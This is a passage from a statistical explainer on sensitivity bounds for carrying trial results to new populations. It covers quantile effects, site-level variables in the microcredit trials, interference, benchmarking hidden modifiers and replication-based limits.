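A job programme might raise average earnings while doing nothing for the lowest-paid tenth, which would not be visible in the average effect. *Nested Sensitivity Envelopes for Transported Quantile Treatment Effects* (Wang, 2026), a working manuscript from May, extends the outcome-shift model to *quantile effects*, such as the difference between median earnings with and without the programme.

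The extension applies the success-rate formulas to the event that the outcome is at most a threshold $y$. This event either happens or doesn't, so the formulas limit its probability in the target. Averaging these limits over the target's covariates, for every threshold, gives a lower and an upper curve for the target's outcome distribution. The analyst reads the lowest and highest possible median off the two curves. Wang proves that each curve is a possible outcome distribution for the target, so the quantile bounds are sharp.

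For people with the same covariates and Λ = 1.5, the target's median under a given treatment must be between the trial's 33rd and 67th percentiles, and its 10th percentile must be between the trial's 7th and 15th. The lower bound on a quantile effect is the lowest treated quantile minus the highest untreated one, and the upper bound is the highest treated quantile minus the lowest untreated one, so the interval includes the uncertainty from both arms. If outcomes can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, some effects inside the interval may be impossible. Wang therefore reports the interval between the lowest and highest possible effects rather than the exact set of possible effects.

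The manuscript also covers original studies that weren't randomized. It applies two limits one after the other, Tan's limit on how far hidden confounding can shift the odds of treatment and the limit Λ on outcome shift. The tipping point is then a curve, called the *breakdown frontier*, of pairs of limits at which the interval first includes zero. For a randomized trial, Tan's limit can be set to 1, which leaves only Λ.

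### Outcomes that never occur in the trial

The main weakness of the likelihood-ratio model is that an outcome with zero probability in the trial must also have zero probability in the target, however large Λ is, because any multiple of zero is zero. Wang assumes this explicitly, and the definition used by Asiaee and colleagues implies it. Tilting has the same limitation.

Suppose 14% of treated participants recover and nobody recovers without treatment, so the effect is again 14 points. The untreated recovery rate in the target is zero for every Λ, while the treated rate is at least 14% divided by Λ. The lower bound never reaches zero, so the tipping point is infinite and the result looks perfectly robust. But if the target has milder cases, many of them might recover without treatment, and the treatment might even slow their recovery. Raising Λ leads to the worst-case bounds in the running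 example, where both success and failure occur in both arms, but not here, because the untreated rate stays at zero.

Harmful side effects raise the same concern. If none of 300 treated participants has liver failure, the data are still compatible with a true risk of up to about 1%, using the usual 95% limit. The sorting algorithm can only reweight outcomes that participants had, so it would give a risk of zero in the target. Allowing for sampling error and then applying Λ = 2 gives a risk of up to 2%. Even that allowance isn't enough if clinics use a higher dose that causes a reaction the trial's dose could not.

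An analyst can protect against such surprises by exempting a small share of the target from the limit, much as if the trial had left these people out. If 2% of the target could respond in any way and Λ = 1.1 holds for everyone else, the interval in the running example widens from [5.4, 21.8] to [3.3, 23.4] points.

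## What if the setting, and not the people, changes the effect?

The hidden trait in the running example varies from person to person, but some things that change an effect are the same for everyone at a site. Microcredit programmes, which make small loans to poor households, are an example. J-PAL's *where credit is due*, a bulletin from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, compares seven loan products tested in randomized trials. Six charged between 12% and 60% interest a year, and the seventh, in Mexico, charged about 110%. According to Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty*, some lenders accepted only women and some lent only to groups. The estimated effect on yearly profits ranged from more than $700 in Bosnia to zero in Mongolia.

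A *site-level variable* is a feature that everyone at one site shares, such as the interest rate. If the interest rate changes the effect of a loan, the transport assumption fails even when borrowers in two countries are alike in every other way. Reweighting can't fix this, because the Mexican trial has no borrowers with low-interest loans to weight more heavily. A likelihood-ratio limit covers this kind of departure, but it doesn't use evidence from trials at several sites about why effects differ.

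### Why more participants do not help

Suppose a treatment raises the success rate by 14 points at one clinic and by 26 points at another, and the patients are alike. The second clinic has one more nurse per ward and makes one more follow-up visit. The extra 12 points could come from the nurse, the visit or both. With a million patients at each clinic, researchers would know the treatment's effect at each one almost exactly, but they still couldn't tell how much the nurse or the visit contributed, because the clinics differ in both.

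In general, $S$ sites give at most $S-1$ independent comparisons, so separating the influence of $p$ site-level variables takes at least $p+1$ sites. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, derive bounds for the common case where researchers have fewer sites than that. They assume that the average outcome $m_{a,s}$ under treatment $a$ at site $s$ changes in a straight line with the site's features:

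$$m_{a,s} = \alpha_a + c_s^{\top}\beta_a.$$

Here $c_s$ is a list of $p$ numbers describing the site, and $\beta_a$ is a list of $p$ unknown coefficients. The product $c_s^{\top}\beta_a$ multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. Subtracting the equation for site 1 removes the constant $\alpha_a$:

$$(c_s-c_1)^{\top}\beta_a = m_{a,s}-m_{a,1}, \qquad s=2,\dots,S.$$

This leaves $S-1$ equations for $p$ unknowns in each arm. If $c_T$ describes the target site, the target effect is the effect at site 1 plus an adjustment for the different setting:

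$$\tau_{\text{target}} = m_{1,1}-m_{0,1} + (c_T-c_1)^{\top}(\beta_1-\beta_0).$$

The *feasible set* contains all the coefficients that satisfy these equations and any further limits the analyst imposes. A computer searches this set for the coefficients that give the lowest and highest target effects, and these two effects are the bounds.

### One target settled, another left open

Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate the method with two sites and two features, as in the clinic example. Let $\theta_1$ be the number of points an extra nurse adds to the effect, and $\theta_2$ the number an extra visit adds. The two trials show that $\theta_1+\theta_2=12$.

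A third clinic with two extra nurses and two extra visits is outside the range tested, but its effect would be 14 + 2 × 12 = 38 points however the 12 points divide between nurse and visit. This figure depends entirely on the straight-line assumption, since neither trial shows that a second nurse adds as much as the first. A clinic with one extra nurse and no extra visit would have an effect of $14+\theta_1$, which could be anything the outcome scale allows, even though its staffing and visit schedule each occurred in a trial. Under the straight-line assumption, the trials determine the effect at a new clinic only if its features differ from those of a tested site by a combination of the differences between the tested sites.

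To learn something about the clinic with only the extra nurse, the analyst has to restrict the coefficients. A *magnitude cap* limits the size of each. If neither feature can change the effect by more than 10 points, the visit accounts for at most 10 of the 12 points and the nurse for at least 2. A *sign restriction* uses knowledge about direction, for example that neither an extra nurse nor an extra visit makes the treatment less effective.

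| Restriction | Points from the extra nurse | Effect with the extra nurse only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature reduces the effect | 0 to 12 | 14 to 26 |
| Cap of 10 points | 2 to 10 | 16 to 24 |
| Cap of 8 points | 4 to 8 | 18 to 22 |
| Cap of 6 points | 6 | 20 |
| Cap of 5 points | no solution | no solution |

As the cap is tightened, the interval shrinks to a single number just before the cap contradicts the data. A very narrow interval can therefore mean that the cap is barely consistent with the data.

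The *effect hierarchy* restriction comes from the design of experiments, where statisticians expect the direct effects of variables to matter more than their squares and interactions. An interaction here is any extra benefit from having the nurse and the visit together. If we add an interaction $\theta_{12}$ to the example, the trials show only that $\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_{12}=12$. With a cap of 10 points, the nurse's effect could be anywhere from −8 to 10 points, so the effect at the clinic with only the extra nurse is between 6 and 24.

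Boyarsky and colleagues require every higher-order coefficient to be at most $\kappa$ times the size of every direct coefficient in the same treatment arm. With $\kappa=0$ there are no interactions or squares, and with $\kappa=1$ none can be larger than the smallest direct coefficient. Applying $\kappa=1$ to the treatment effect itself in the example narrows the range from 6–24 points to 15–24. A milder alternative limits the total size of the higher-order coefficients relative to the total size of the direct ones, so one interaction can be large if the others are small.

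Whether a set of effects satisfies the hierarchy depends on which value the analyst codes as zero. For example, $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=10$ and $\theta_{12}=1$ satisfy it. If the analyst codes the standard clinic as having one visit instead of zero, the nurse's coefficient becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The effects at every clinic don't change, but the coefficients now violate the hierarchy. Boyarsky and colleagues tell analysts to fix the features and their scales before choosing restrictions. That prevents analysts from picking a convenient scale afterwards, but it doesn't show which scale is right.

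### Allowing for different people as well

Sites usually differ in their people as well as their settings. The full model therefore adds the individual covariates $X$:

$$E[Y(a)\mid X,C] = g_a(X) + C^{\top}\beta_a,$$

where $C$ is the list of features at the person's site. Statisticians call this a *partly linear* model, because the function $g_a$ can have any shape while the site's features still enter in a straight line. The analyst adjusts the comparisons between sites for differences in their populations, then averages over the target's covariates. This requires overlap on the individual covariates, but even perfect overlap does not identify the missing site-level coefficients.

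The model assumes that, within each treatment arm, a site's features shift the average outcome by the same amount for everyone. The interest rate therefore can't matter more to people who already own a business, which may be unrealistic. In India, according to J-PAL, the profit gains three years after microcredit arrived were concentrated among the most profitable pre-existing businesses. Their owners might respond to expensive credit differently from someone starting a first business. The bounds cover only the uncertainty from having too few sites when the model is correct, not the possibility that the model is wrong in this way.

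Estimation error can also make the bounds too narrow. To adjust for individual covariates, the analyst predicts each site's features from its participants' characteristics and uses the residuals. If the analyst predicts the interest rate, loan size and other features separately, small prediction errors look like extra variation between sites. The equations can then appear to determine every coefficient, which shrinks the bounds to a single point. Boyarsky and colleagues avoid this by estimating the probability that each participant comes from each site, then using those probabilities to calculate the expected features.

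### Microcredit with one country held out

Meager (2019) analysed the seven microcredit trials together in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*. Boyarsky and colleagues use the same data to imitate a policymaker whose country has not yet run a trial. They hide one country's outcomes, calculate bounds from the other six trials, and compare the bounds with the hidden result. They report this comparison for Bosnia and Morocco, where access to microcredit raised household revenue by an estimated 79.8 and 80.9 units respectively.

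The site-level variables are the type of promotion, the interest rate and the average loan size relative to income. These variables, their squares and their pairwise interactions have nine coefficients in each arm. Six sites give only five comparisons, so four combinations of the coefficients remain undetermined.

Boyarsky and colleagues add three restrictions in turn. Under the cap, a one-standard-deviation change in any of the nine terms shifts revenue by at most one standard deviation. The sign restriction requires that, at a site with typical lending terms, more expensive credit doesn't make access to credit more beneficial. The last restriction is the effect hierarchy with $\kappa=1$. The widths marked "about" are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

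| Restrictions | Width for Bosnia | Width for Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude cap | about 4,820 | about 9,310 |
| In addition, the interest-rate sign | 4,389.5 | about 6,490 |
| In addition, the effect hierarchy | 90.2 | 6,416.5 |

With all three restrictions, the bounds for Bosnia are 37.1 to 127.3. They exclude zero and contain the held-out estimate of 79.8. The bounds for Morocco are −1,653.1 to 4,763.4, so the sign of the effect is unknown.

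Morocco requires more extrapolation than Bosnia. Boyarsky and colleagues measured the distance between each country's features and the average of the six source sites. The share of that distance in directions in which the source sites do not vary was 46% for Bosnia and 89% for Morocco. The hierarchy also helps little with Morocco because it limits the coefficients for treated and untreated households separately, while the effect depends on the difference between them. The two sets of coefficients can shift together and leave that difference almost unchanged.

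### How secure is the Bosnia result?

The interval from 37.1 to 127.3 does not account for sampling error. The 95% confidence intervals for its two endpoints together range from −1,069.6 to 1,407.0, so the trials do not establish a positive effect in Bosnia.

The result also depends on how the data happen to be divided. The method splits the participants into groups, fits its prediction models on some groups and applies them to the others. Boyarsky and colleagues tried seven ways of splitting. In four of them, no coefficients satisfied both the estimated equations and the restrictions, so there were no bounds. In the other three, the lower bound ranged from 0.3 to 37.1, with the headline result at the favourable end. The failures are probably related to the narrow interval, because restrictions that leave very few possible coefficients can easily leave none after a small error in the data,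 as with the clinics and the cap of 6 points.

Nearly all the narrowing comes from one version of the hierarchy. Even without the sign restriction, it gives bounds of 37.1 to 163.1. Boyarsky and colleagues also tried a milder rule, which compares each interaction only with the variables that make it up. For example, the interaction between promotion and loan size can't be larger than the direct coefficient of promotion or of loan size. This rule narrows the bounds by only 4.3%, compared with 97.4% for the stronger one, and doesn't determine the sign of the effect.

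The stronger rule narrows the bounds so much in Bosnia because the interest rate has the smallest direct coefficient, and that coefficient limits all six squared and interaction terms. The largest share of the narrowing comes from limiting the interaction between promotion and loan size, which doesn't involve the interest rate. There is no obvious economic reason why a weak direct effect of interest rates would make that interaction small, and the general expectation that direct effects matter more than interactions doesn't imply it. The milder rule seems closer to what most analysts would defend.

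The result also depends on including all six source trials. Leaving out any one of them reduces the number of comparisons from five to four and produces an interval that includes zero. Changing Bosnia's lending terms matters less. The bounds stay positive at all 21 interest rates that Boyarsky and colleagues tried, and at 16 of 21 loan sizes. The sign becomes uncertain only for loans much larger than Bosnia's.

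The interval contains 79.8, but this is also only weak evidence for the method, because it is one success in one country and the held-out estimate is uncertain. In its summary of the seven trials, J-PAL marks an increase in business revenue only for Mexico and Morocco. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend choosing restrictions before looking at the target's outcomes, but the results of these trials had been public for years.

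Meager was more optimistic about carrying results from one country to another. She found moderate true differences between the seven sites and concluded that external validity was reasonable. The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions. Meager used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats the effects at different sites as draws from one distribution, so the spread among the tested sites indicates what to expect at a new one. Boyarsky and colleagues make no such assumption, and their cap is so loose that the upper bound for Morocco is almost 60 times the effect measured there. An analyst who finds such effects absurd could justify a lower cap. But treating Morocco as a typical draw is also questionable, because its lending terms differ so much from those at the other six sites.

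Boyarsky and colleagues advise analysts to add restrictions one at a time, try them in different orders, and report every combination that has no solution or no finite bounds. In the Bosnia analysis, this makes it easy to see that the positive sign comes from the hierarchy.

### When one person's treatment affects another

How many people around someone get the treatment can also differ from place to place. *Interference* occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. With a vaccine, for example, each person's risk depends partly on how many neighbours are vaccinated:

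| Neighbours | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few vaccinated | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Most vaccinated | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

If 80% of trial participants live among mostly unvaccinated neighbours, the average reduction in the trial is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 8.5 points. If only 20% of the target population do, the average reduction there is 4 points. Even if the two populations were identical in age, health and every other individual characteristic, a researcher who ignored the neighbours would overstate the effect in the target population by 4.5 points.

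Ortyashov and Ghassami (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference*, derive a formula for this bias. A person's *spillover effect* is the change in that person's outcome caused by the neighbours' treatments. It can depend on the person's own treatment, so let $\gamma_1$ be the spillover for someone who is treated and $\gamma_0$ the spillover for the same person untreated. Let $\tau_0$ be the effect of the person's own treatment when none of the neighbours get it, and let $w$ be the weight that would make the trial match the target on neighbours' treatments and all other relevant characteristics. For a trial that assigns each participant independently with known probabilities, the bias from applying the unweighted result to the target is

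$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{Cov}(\tau_0,\,1-w) + \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma_1-\gamma_0,\,1-w).$$

The first covariance is the bias that would exist without interference, and it matches Huang's formula above. The second covariance is the bias from spillovers. In a study without randomization, two more terms account for hidden causes of who gets treated.

If the starting point in the vaccine example is "few vaccinated", the effect of a person's own vaccination is 10 points for everyone, so the first covariance is zero. Having mostly vaccinated neighbours lowers the risk by 15 points for an unvaccinated person but only 7.5 points for a vaccinated one, a difference of 7.5 points. People with such neighbours make up a fifth of the trial and four fifths of the target, so each should have a weight of 4 but has a weight of 1. The second covariance is therefore 0.2 × 7.5 × (4 − 1) = 4.5 points, which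 is the whole bias.

Ortyashov and Ghassami, like Huang, split each covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations, and they suggest limits for each part. For example, if the ideal weights lie between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, their standard deviation is at most $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 1.5 when $\alpha$ is 4. The most cautious limits are too loose to be useful. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation of individual effects could be as high as 100 points, which allows a bias of 150 points from the first covariance alone. Narrower bounds require knowledge about how much spillovers vary. Ortyashov and Ghassami don't apply the method to data, so it is unclear how often researchers would have that knowledge.

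The spillover bias disappears if the two populations differ only in how they distribute the treatment, and if neighbours' treatments add the same amount to a person's outcome whether or not that person is treated. The personal effect is then the same in both places. The vaccine doesn't meet the second condition, because an unvaccinated person gains more from vaccinated neighbours than a vaccinated person does.

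Researchers with data on the networks in both places may be able to adjust for interference directly. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) gives conditions under which personal, spillover and total effects all carry over from one network to another. People with the same characteristics, similar neighbours and similar network positions must have the same average outcomes in both networks under the same treatments, and the trial's network must include the kinds of people and connections found in the target. These are the transport and overlap assumptions with the network added to the covariates. An unrecorded difference in how often neighbours meet could still violate the transport assumption.

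The personal effect can also be the wrong quantity for a decision about a whole programme. In the target population, vaccination reduces a person's own risk by only 4 points on average when their neighbours' vaccination status is held fixed. But the risk is 2.5% for a vaccinated person with mostly vaccinated neighbours, compared with 20% for an unvaccinated person with mostly unvaccinated neighbours. An official who considered only the 4-point reduction would miss most of the benefit of a large vaccination campaign.

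An analyst with trials from several places could treat the share of people vaccinated as another site-level variable in the framework of Boyarsky and colleagues. This would add at least one more unknown coefficient to each arm. If every trial vaccinated half the local population, the share would not vary between sites, and even a hundred such trials could not show what happens when nearly everyone gets the vaccine.

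## How large a departure is plausible?

The width of the bounds depends on a number that the analyst must choose, because the trial and target data can't supply it. For example, the likelihood-ratio limit Λ restricts how much each outcome's probability can differ between the target and the trial, but nobody has observed the target's outcomes. In the running example, the data fit target effects of 14, 6 and 18 points equally well, so they can't show whether the target's treated outcomes differ from the trial's by a factor of 1, 1.17 or 1.10.

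Huang points out that the same is true of a hidden modifier, since the data identify neither the bias it causes nor what kind of variable it is. The analyst therefore has to either defend a value with outside evidence or report the results in a way that doesn't require choosing one.

### Tipping points

Asiaee and colleagues recommend reporting a tipping point for Λ, so that the analyst doesn't have to commit to a single value. In the running example, the treatment is certain to help on average as long as no outcome is more than about 1.16 times as probable in one population as in the other. Readers who find a larger shift implausible can accept the conclusion.

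Readers still have to decide whether 1.16 is large, and few doctors or officials have an intuition for likelihood ratios. Huang's robustness value is similarly hard to interpret. For one job-training result it was 0.41, so a missing variable could cancel the effect if the errors it caused explained 41% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the individual effects. Huang leaves researchers to judge whether such a variable is plausible, and warns that the robustness value can't rule one out.

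How robust a result seems also depends on the scale used for the tipping point. In the running example, a tipping point of 1.16 makes the result sound fragile. But if the hidden trait is the only difference between the populations, its share would have to fall from 70% in the trial to zero in the target, which makes the same result sound robust. The second figure is more reassuring only because it rests on a much stronger assumption about how the populations differ.

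A decision may also require more than a positive effect, which lowers the tipping point. If side effects make the treatment worthwhile only when the benefit exceeds 10 points, the tipping point is a Λ of about 1.05. Accounting for sampling error lowers it further. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval already starts just above zero, so almost any departure would make a benefit uncertain.

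### Benchmarking against a measured covariate

Benchmarking gives readers something familiar to compare with the tipping point. The analyst omits one of the measured covariates, works out how much difference that makes, and asks whether an unmeasured variable could plausibly matter more.

Asiaee and colleagues set out the steps for their method, which measures a modifier by the product of two shares of variation. Suppose the covariate is age. The analyst first predicts trial membership from all the covariates, then again without age. If $R^2_{\text{all}}$ and $R^2_{\text{no age}}$ are the shares of variation that the two models explain, age's own share is

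$$R^2_{S,\text{age}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{all}} - R^2_{\text{no age}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{no age}}}.$$

If the covariates explain 20% of the variation when age is included and 15% when it is left out, age explains 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%, of the variation the other covariates leave unexplained. The analyst next uses the trial to estimate how much of the remaining variation in treatment effects age explains. If that is 34%, the product is 0.059 × 0.34 ≈ 0.02. The analyst then compares this product with the robustness value, which is the product that a hidden modifier would need to cancel the effect.

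In Asiaee and colleagues' hypothetical case, the robustness value is 0.04, and age, the strongest measured modifier, has a product of 0.02. They conclude that a hidden modifier would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the sign.

The comparison of products is correct, but it makes the result look safer than it is because the bias grows with the square root of the product. A hidden modifier only as strong as age could remove $\sqrt{0.02/0.04}$, or 71%, of the effect, so a transported effect of 14 points could really be 4. If the treatment is worthwhile only above 10 points, a product of about 0.003, one sixth of age's, would be enough to change the recommendation.

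Robustness values depend on the spread of individual effects, which is unknown. Benchmarking eases this problem because the benchmark for age depends on the same spread. If the analyst uses the same figure for the spread in both calculations, most of the error cancels in the comparison.

Analysts can also benchmark Λ by comparing the outcomes of younger and older participants within one arm of the trial, as Asiaee and colleagues suggest. If 58% of younger and 50% of older treated participants succeed, the failure rates are 42% and 50%, which gives a Λ of 1.19. But this comparison treats a hidden trait as if everyone in one population had it and nobody in the other did. If young people made up 70% of the trial and 30% of the target, the treated success rate would fall only from 55.6% to 52.4%, for a Λ of about 1.07. For continuous outcomes, the estimated ratios are also noisy, especially for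 extreme values. Asiaee and colleagues treat this benchmark only as a rough guide.

### A benchmark checked against other sites

Huang tried benchmarking on a national study of the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme that helped people find work. From 1987 to 1989, researchers randomly assigned access to the programme at 16 sites. Huang used the 636 adult women at the Omaha, Nebraska, site to predict the effect for the 5,466 women at the other 15.

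In Omaha, access to the programme raised earnings by \$1,110. Reweighting the Omaha sample to match the other sites on age, race, education, earlier earnings and a few other covariates raised the estimate to \$1,360. Huang then dropped each covariate in turn and recalculated the weights. If leaving out a covariate causes errors whose variance is a fraction $r$ of the variance of the current weights, an equally strong hidden variable has an $R^2$ of $r/(1+r)$ rather than $r$, because it would add to the variation in the weights.

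| Covariate | $R^2$ (share of variation in ideal weights) | Correlation with individual effects | Bias from an equally strong hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier earnings | 0.04 | 0.59 | +\$310 |
| Age | 0.06 | 0.75 | +\$480 |
| Being Black | 0.20 | −0.49 | −\$630 |
| Years of education | 0.00 | 0.28 | +\$20 |

A positive bias means that the \$1,360 estimate is too high. To reduce it to zero, a hidden variable would have to cause nearly three times as much bias as age, or more than twice as much as race and in the opposite direction. Huang concludes that only a variable substantially stronger than any measured covariate could do this. The measured effect at the other 15 sites was \$1,250, close to the estimate.

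This is mild support for benchmarking, because there was little bias to find. The unadjusted Omaha estimate was only \$140 from the measured effect, and reweighting reduced the gap to \$110. A hidden variable could also combine the strengths of different covariates. If it changed the weights as much as race does, and the errors from omitting it were as closely correlated with effects as those from omitting age, Huang's formula gives a bias of about \$960. That is 70% of the estimate, even though the table already contains a value at least as large for each of the two parameters.

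### Can a hidden variable be stronger than every measured one?

A hidden trait can change the treatment effect by more than a benchmark based on the recorded traits. Suppose the trial in the running example had recorded only sex, and sex made no difference to the treatment effect. The benchmark would be zero, but the hidden trait would still remove more than half of the effect.

Whether measured variables are a good guide to hidden ones depends on why researchers chose to measure them. If researchers began with the variables they thought most important, the ones they left out are probably weaker. In the job-training study, race, age and earlier earnings had the largest benchmarks, and the original researchers had also found that effects differed strongly by those variables.

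But researchers also record what is easy to record. Age is routinely recorded, while motivation, which the original job-training researchers suspected might matter, is hard to measure. Analysts can also adjust only for covariates that appear in both the trial and the target data. In the smoking trial that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the addiction score was an important modifier, but the national survey didn't include it, so a benchmark using only the shared covariates would have left it out.

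A covariate can also look weak because another one carries much of the same information. Dropping years of education barely changed the weights in Omaha, perhaps because they still accounted for whether a woman had finished high school. It would be a mistake to trust the result just because a hidden variable would have to be 60 times as strong as years of education. With Huang's method, the analyst can drop several covariates together, which gives a better comparison when they overlap or when there may be several hidden variables.

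### Scaling up the measured difference

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Emily Oster proposed an approximation that uses all the measured covariates at once. It starts with how far the estimate moves when the analyst adjusts for them, and assumes that the total difference between trial and target is some multiple Φ (phi) of that movement:

$$\tau_{\text{trial}} - \tau_{\text{target}} \approx \Phi\,\big(\tau_{\text{trial}} - \tau_{\text{adjusted}}\big).$$

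If Φ is 1, the measured covariates account for the whole difference, as the transport assumption implies. If Φ is 2, hidden differences matter as much as measured ones and work in the same direction.

In the Ugandan grant programme discussed earlier, adjustment reduced the gain in training from 337 hours to 207. With Φ = 2, the target effect would be 337 − 2 × 130 = 77 hours, and it would reach zero at a Φ of about 2.6. For Omaha, adjustment increased the estimate, so Φ = 2 increases it further, to \$1,610. To cancel that effect, hidden selection would have to act in the opposite direction from measured selection and be more than five times as strong.

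Many people will find a likelihood ratio harder to discuss than the question of whether hidden differences matter more than measured ones. But the data don't determine Φ either. The approximation also has the same weakness as the proxy method of Andridge and colleagues. If adjusting for the measured covariates doesn't change the estimate, any multiple of that change is zero, and the result looks robust however large Φ is.

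### How unusual must a group be before the effect disappears?

Analysts don't always know the target population. A health ministry may want to know whether a result will still hold in ten years, when the population will have changed. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask what the average effect would be in the worst-off part of the study population. Let $\tau(X)$ be the average effect for people with covariates $X$. For a beneficial treatment, their measure is

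$$W(\alpha) = \text{the average of } \tau(X) \text{ over the share } \alpha \text{ of people with the smallest } \tau(X).$$

When $\alpha = 1$, $W(\alpha)$ is the ordinary average effect. As $\alpha$ shrinks, $W(\alpha)$ averages over a smaller group, the people whose covariates predict the least benefit. If $W(0.2)$ is positive, the treatment has a positive average effect in every covariate-defined group that makes up at least 20% of the study population.

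If someone had recorded the trait in the running example, the worst-off 30% of participants would be those without it. They gain nothing, so $W(0.3)$ would be zero. At α = 43%, the worst-off group would contain all of them plus some people with the trait, and its average effect would be 6 points. This equals the target effect because a group with the target's mix of 30% with the trait and 70% without can make up at most 43% of the trial.

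Jeong and Namkoong suggest choosing α from the size of the smallest group that matters, or choosing a smaller value if the study population is unrepresentative. Smaller values require more data, since fewer participants resemble the worst-off group. An analyst who doesn't want to choose can report the α at which the effect reaches zero. In one of their illustrations, effects follow a bell curve with an average benefit of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out only the 5% of people who benefit most is enough to turn the average benefit into a harm. (For a group of 90%, Jeong and Namkoong give an average harm of 0.184. Their formula gives about 0.095, but the sign is the same.)

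They also use 2009 survey data on whether Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income Americans, led people to visit a doctor more often. Among Hispanic citizens, the sign of the estimated effect depended on whether they had a professional degree. Checking education and ethnicity separately might have missed this, but the worst-case measure searches over combinations of covariates.

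Similarly, Devaux and Egami's measure of external robustness quantifies how different a population would have to be from the trial's participants for the average effect to disappear.

Both measures vary only the mix of measured covariates. Jeong and Namkoong assume that people with the same covariates respond alike in every group, which is the same transport assumption. If nobody recorded the trait in the running example, the predicted effect is 14 points for everyone, so $W(\alpha)$ is 14 at every α. These measures can show that a result is fragile, but a good score gives no information about hidden modifiers.

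### What replications show about hidden differences

Benchmarking and the Andrews–Oster approximation assume that measured differences are informative about hidden ones. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) tested this assumption on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project studied moral judgement in 29 populations, and its leader invited laboratories where the original findings were expected to hold. Many Labs 1 covered a broader set of findings at 36 sites, and its laboratories volunteered. Together the projects contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses.

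For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one site in every pair as the trial and the other as the target. They predicted the effect in the target using only the target's covariates, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, then compared the prediction with the target's own result.

Even after adjusting for covariates, the 95% prediction intervals contained the target's result less than 95% of the time, whether the adjustment used a doubly robust estimator or weights that matched the covariate averages. Coverage was sometimes lower than for intervals that assumed the sites were identical, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences in effects between sites.

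They then asked whether the covariates could at least predict the *size* of the unexplained difference. This required putting both kinds of difference on a common scale. For the $L$ measured covariates, they averaged the squared differences between the two sites in units of each covariate's standard deviation:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\bar X_{\ell,\text{target}}-\bar X_{\ell,\text{trial}}\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{trial}}(X_\ell)}}.$$

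For the unexplained part, they divided the difference between the target effect and the adjusted estimate by a standard deviation $s$:

$$t_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\tau_{\text{target}}-\tau_{\text{adjusted}}}{s}.$$

Here $s$ measures how much participants' contributions to the effect estimate vary around what their covariates predict. If half the participants get the treatment, a treated person with outcome $Y$ contributes $2Y$ and an untreated person contributes $-2Y$. These contributions average to the treatment effect, but they vary much more than the individual effects do.

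On this scale, the hidden difference was usually smaller than the measured one. The two also tended to grow together; for example, both were larger between American and foreign sites than between pairs of American sites. Without the rescaling, the pattern either disappeared or produced much wider intervals.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random change. In the model, the population consists of many small groups, defined by both measured and hidden characteristics, and each group becomes slightly more or less common at random. Measured and hidden characteristics then shift by similar amounts, so the shift in the measured ones indicates how strong the disturbance was. The hidden difference is smaller on this scale because part of $s$ comes from the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site.

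If the hidden difference is no larger than the measured one, the target effect is within $\tau_{\text{adjusted}} \pm t_X\,s$. In the running example, $s$ is about 136 points. If the trial had recorded covariates that don't modify the effect, and these differed between trial and target by 0.1 standard deviations, the interval would be 14 ± 13.6, or 0.4 to 27.6 points, which contains the true effect of 6. If they differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, the interval would be 7.2 to 20.8 points, which does not contain the true effect.

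### How well did the intervals work?

The preprint *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) compares these intervals with several others. These intervals contained the target's result at least 95% of the time for most hypotheses in both projects. Worst-case intervals, which allowed any shift up to a fixed statistical distance, also reached 95% but were much wider. They reached 95% only because the researchers had used the data to set the distance, which an analyst without target outcomes couldn't do.

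Jin and colleagues also replaced the limit of 1 with one learned from other hypotheses at the same sites. This kept coverage close to 95%, with intervals almost as short as if they had known the true ratio of hidden to measured differences. An organisation that runs many experiments in the same places could set its limit in a similar way.

The limit of 1 is not guaranteed to hold 95% of the time. For other confidence levels, Jin and colleagues suggest treating the ratio of hidden to measured differences as following a bell curve with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.75. Taken literally, this means 18% of ratios fall beyond 1 in either direction, and a 95% interval would need a limit of about 1.5. Their model also implies that the limit would hold only about 68% of the time if two sites were identical apart from sampling error and the researchers had measured many covariates.

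The larger concern is that other studies may not resemble these. The laboratories followed the same protocol as closely as they could, and the differences between them were mostly accidental. Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to settings like this and give counterexamples, such as one site that deliberately recruits students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. Many trials select participants in ways that are far from random. A technology company might test a feature on enthusiasts who match its other customers on age and income but are far more enthusiastic. An interval based on age and income would then be much too narrow.

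Even so, this is better evidence than a single benchmark because it comes from thousands of comparisons between sites where the researchers could check the answer. It gives a default limit for studies that vary by accident, but for a trial of volunteers, that limit is better treated as a minimum.

### Choosing the limit to suit the conclusion

If the data can't determine the limit, an analyst can choose one that gives the answer they want. In the running example, a company selling the treatment could set Λ = 1.10 and report that the treatment is certain to help, by between 5 and 22 points. A critic could set Λ = 1.5 and report that the effect could be anything from a 24-point harm to a 43-point benefit. Both calculations are correct, and the trial data can't show which limit is more reasonable.

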